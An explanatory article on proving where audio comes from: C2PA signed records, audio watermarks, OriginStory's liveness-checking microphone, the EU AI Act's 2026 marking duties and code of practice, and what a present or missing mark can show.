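4. Someone who receives the file recomputes the hashes, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

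The signer is usually a company or a device, not the person speaking. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. According to slides from C2PA (2024), people still have to decide for themselves whether to believe the signer.

A platform can accidentally break the link between a recording and its signed record. If it converts an upload to a smaller format and drops the attached data, the audio sounds the same but has no record. If it keeps the old record instead, the hash no longer matches the converted audio, and the check fails just as it would after tampering. A careful platform would sign a new record that refers back to the old one.

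Watermarks can partly solve the problem of platforms stripping the signed record from audio. The signer stores a copy of the record in a database and hides its reference number in the sound, so that a checker can still find it. However, short watermarks allow too few reference numbers for a large service. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 different messages, and the 22 usable bits in each second of WavMark allow about 4.2 million. The service would run out quickly unless it used a longer message or combined the watermark with a fingerprint, a compact description of the sound that it can match against its database.

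### Signing at the microphone

An ordinary signing recorder will sign a fake that someone plays to it through a loudspeaker. The signature would be valid, and it would be true that the device recorded the sound.

OriginStory, a project led by researchers at Arizona State University, tries to close this gap by checking for a live speaker during the recording. It was a winner of the US Federal Trade Commission's voice cloning challenge, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024). Its device measures signals from the speaker's body, compares them with the sound, and marks the audio as human. OriginStory's *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording* describes the mark as either a watermark or a signature, and argues that AI-based detection isn't a long-term solution.

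The hardware plan seems to have changed since the challenge entry. According to the FTC's *The Challenge* page, the entry proposed using sensors that many devices already contain. RedTech's *Proving What's Authentic for the Human Ear* instead describes adding a radar sensor beside the microphone to pick up movements of the lungs and vocal folds. It describes the hardware as still in development, with microphones, headsets and laptops as the first targets and phones coming "eventually". If phones do need a new part, it will be years before most voice messages can carry such a mark.

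Linking the audio to the speaker's body could also help against live voice conversion, which defeats an ordinary liveness check. If the microphone signs the audio before any other software receives it, a converter that alters the voice afterwards will invalidate the signature. This works only if the person at the other end receives the signature and checks it, and an ordinary phone call can't carry one.

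### What the law requires in 2026

Marking is now compulsory for most generators in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. This took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that this grace period became law.

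Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) spell out what this means for sound:

| Situation | Does a duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Company offers a speech or music generator | Yes, it must mark the output |
| AI alters a real voice recording beyond standard editing | Yes, the provider must mark the result |
| Video has both generated pictures and generated sound | Yes, the provider must mark both |
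| Developer releases a complete open-source generator | Yes, as for any other system |
| Developer releases only a bare model | No, but the Commission encourages marking |
| Platform hosts a fake that someone else made | No, but the Commission encourages it to preserve the marks |
| Private person posts a deepfake for personal reasons | No labelling duty, though the generator's provider must still mark the file |

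A song like "I Run", in which software converted a human vocal into another voice, would therefore seem to need a mark if it were made today. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also tell the audience that the content is artificial. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the EU's code of practice calls for a spoken disclaimer for audio-only content.

The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. The code requires two marks on most audio, a signed record and an inaudible watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it. Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free. A fact-checker may now have to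 try each company's tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. Detectors that look for synthesis in unmarked audio remain optional because the drafters judged them not yet mature enough.

#### Who has signed, and who marks audio?

By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed some part of the code. The European Commission's list of signatories among generator companies includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs, Suno or Udio, three of the best-known companies in generated voices and music. Those three may still mark their audio, since a company can comply in its own way if it can satisfy the regulators. Signing the code is a promise, and doesn't show that a given product marks its audio today or that the mark survives an upload.

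Streaming services therefore have reason not to rely on marks yet, and Deezer still uses its own detector.

Models with downloadable weights are the largest gap. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can skip the step that adds a watermark. *P2Mark* (2025) tries to solve this by building the watermark into the speech generator's parameters, so there is no separate step to skip. Its watermark was about as robust as those of AudioSeal and WavMark, and all three did poorly against white noise. But the developer has to choose to include such a watermark, the EU doesn't require it for a model released on its own, and nobody can add one to copies already downloaded.

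### Is audio behind images and video?

Rules and technical standards appear to cover audio about as well as video. The EU's marking duty applies equally to audio, images and video. C2PA's 2024 slides list nine image formats, four video formats and four audio formats (FLAC, MP3, WAV and Broadcast WAV) that can contain a Content Credential. The audio formats cover most recorded music and broadcasting, but they don't include Opus, and they don't cover live calls, which aren't files.

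Audio is further behind photos and video when it comes to signing recordings at the source and labelling them for the audience. Leica began selling a camera that signs its photographs in 2023, whereas OriginStory's microphone is still in development. A signing camera can be fooled by a picture on a screen, much as a signing recorder can be fooled by sound from a loudspeaker. A website can show a label next to a photo or video, and the EU has designed an icon for this purpose. Someone listening to a voice message, a radio programme or a phone call may have no screen in view, and a spoken warning is easy to cut out.

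### What does a mark prove, and what does its absence prove?

A watermark detected in a clean copy is strong evidence that the audio passed through a particular generator. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, since the generator would put the same mark on an audiobook or on speech made for someone who can't speak. San Roman and colleagues also warn that attackers might forge marks on authentic recordings, which would let a politician dismiss an embarrassing recording as AI-generated.

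A missing watermark proves much less. Suppose a share *p* of the clips someone receives are fake, a share *m* of those fakes come from generators that add a mark, and the detector finds a share *t* of the marks. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a clip without a detected mark is fake is

$$\frac{p\,(1-mt)}{1-pmt}.$$

Suppose 10% of clips are fake, half of the fakes carry watermarks, and the detector finds 90% of those. If it finds no watermark in a clip, the chance that the clip is fake falls from 10% to 5.8%. But a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If only 5% of fakes carry one, the chance falls only to 9.6%.

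Signed records are more useful for people who want others to believe a genuine recording. A broadcaster can sign its interviews, and a listener with the original file can then confirm that nobody has changed it since. The signature can't show that the speaker was telling the truth, or that the broadcaster recorded the whole conversation. Most genuine audio has no signature, including nearly everything recorded before 2026 and most voice messages sent today, so anyone who distrusted unsigned audio would distrust almost all the genuine audio they heard.
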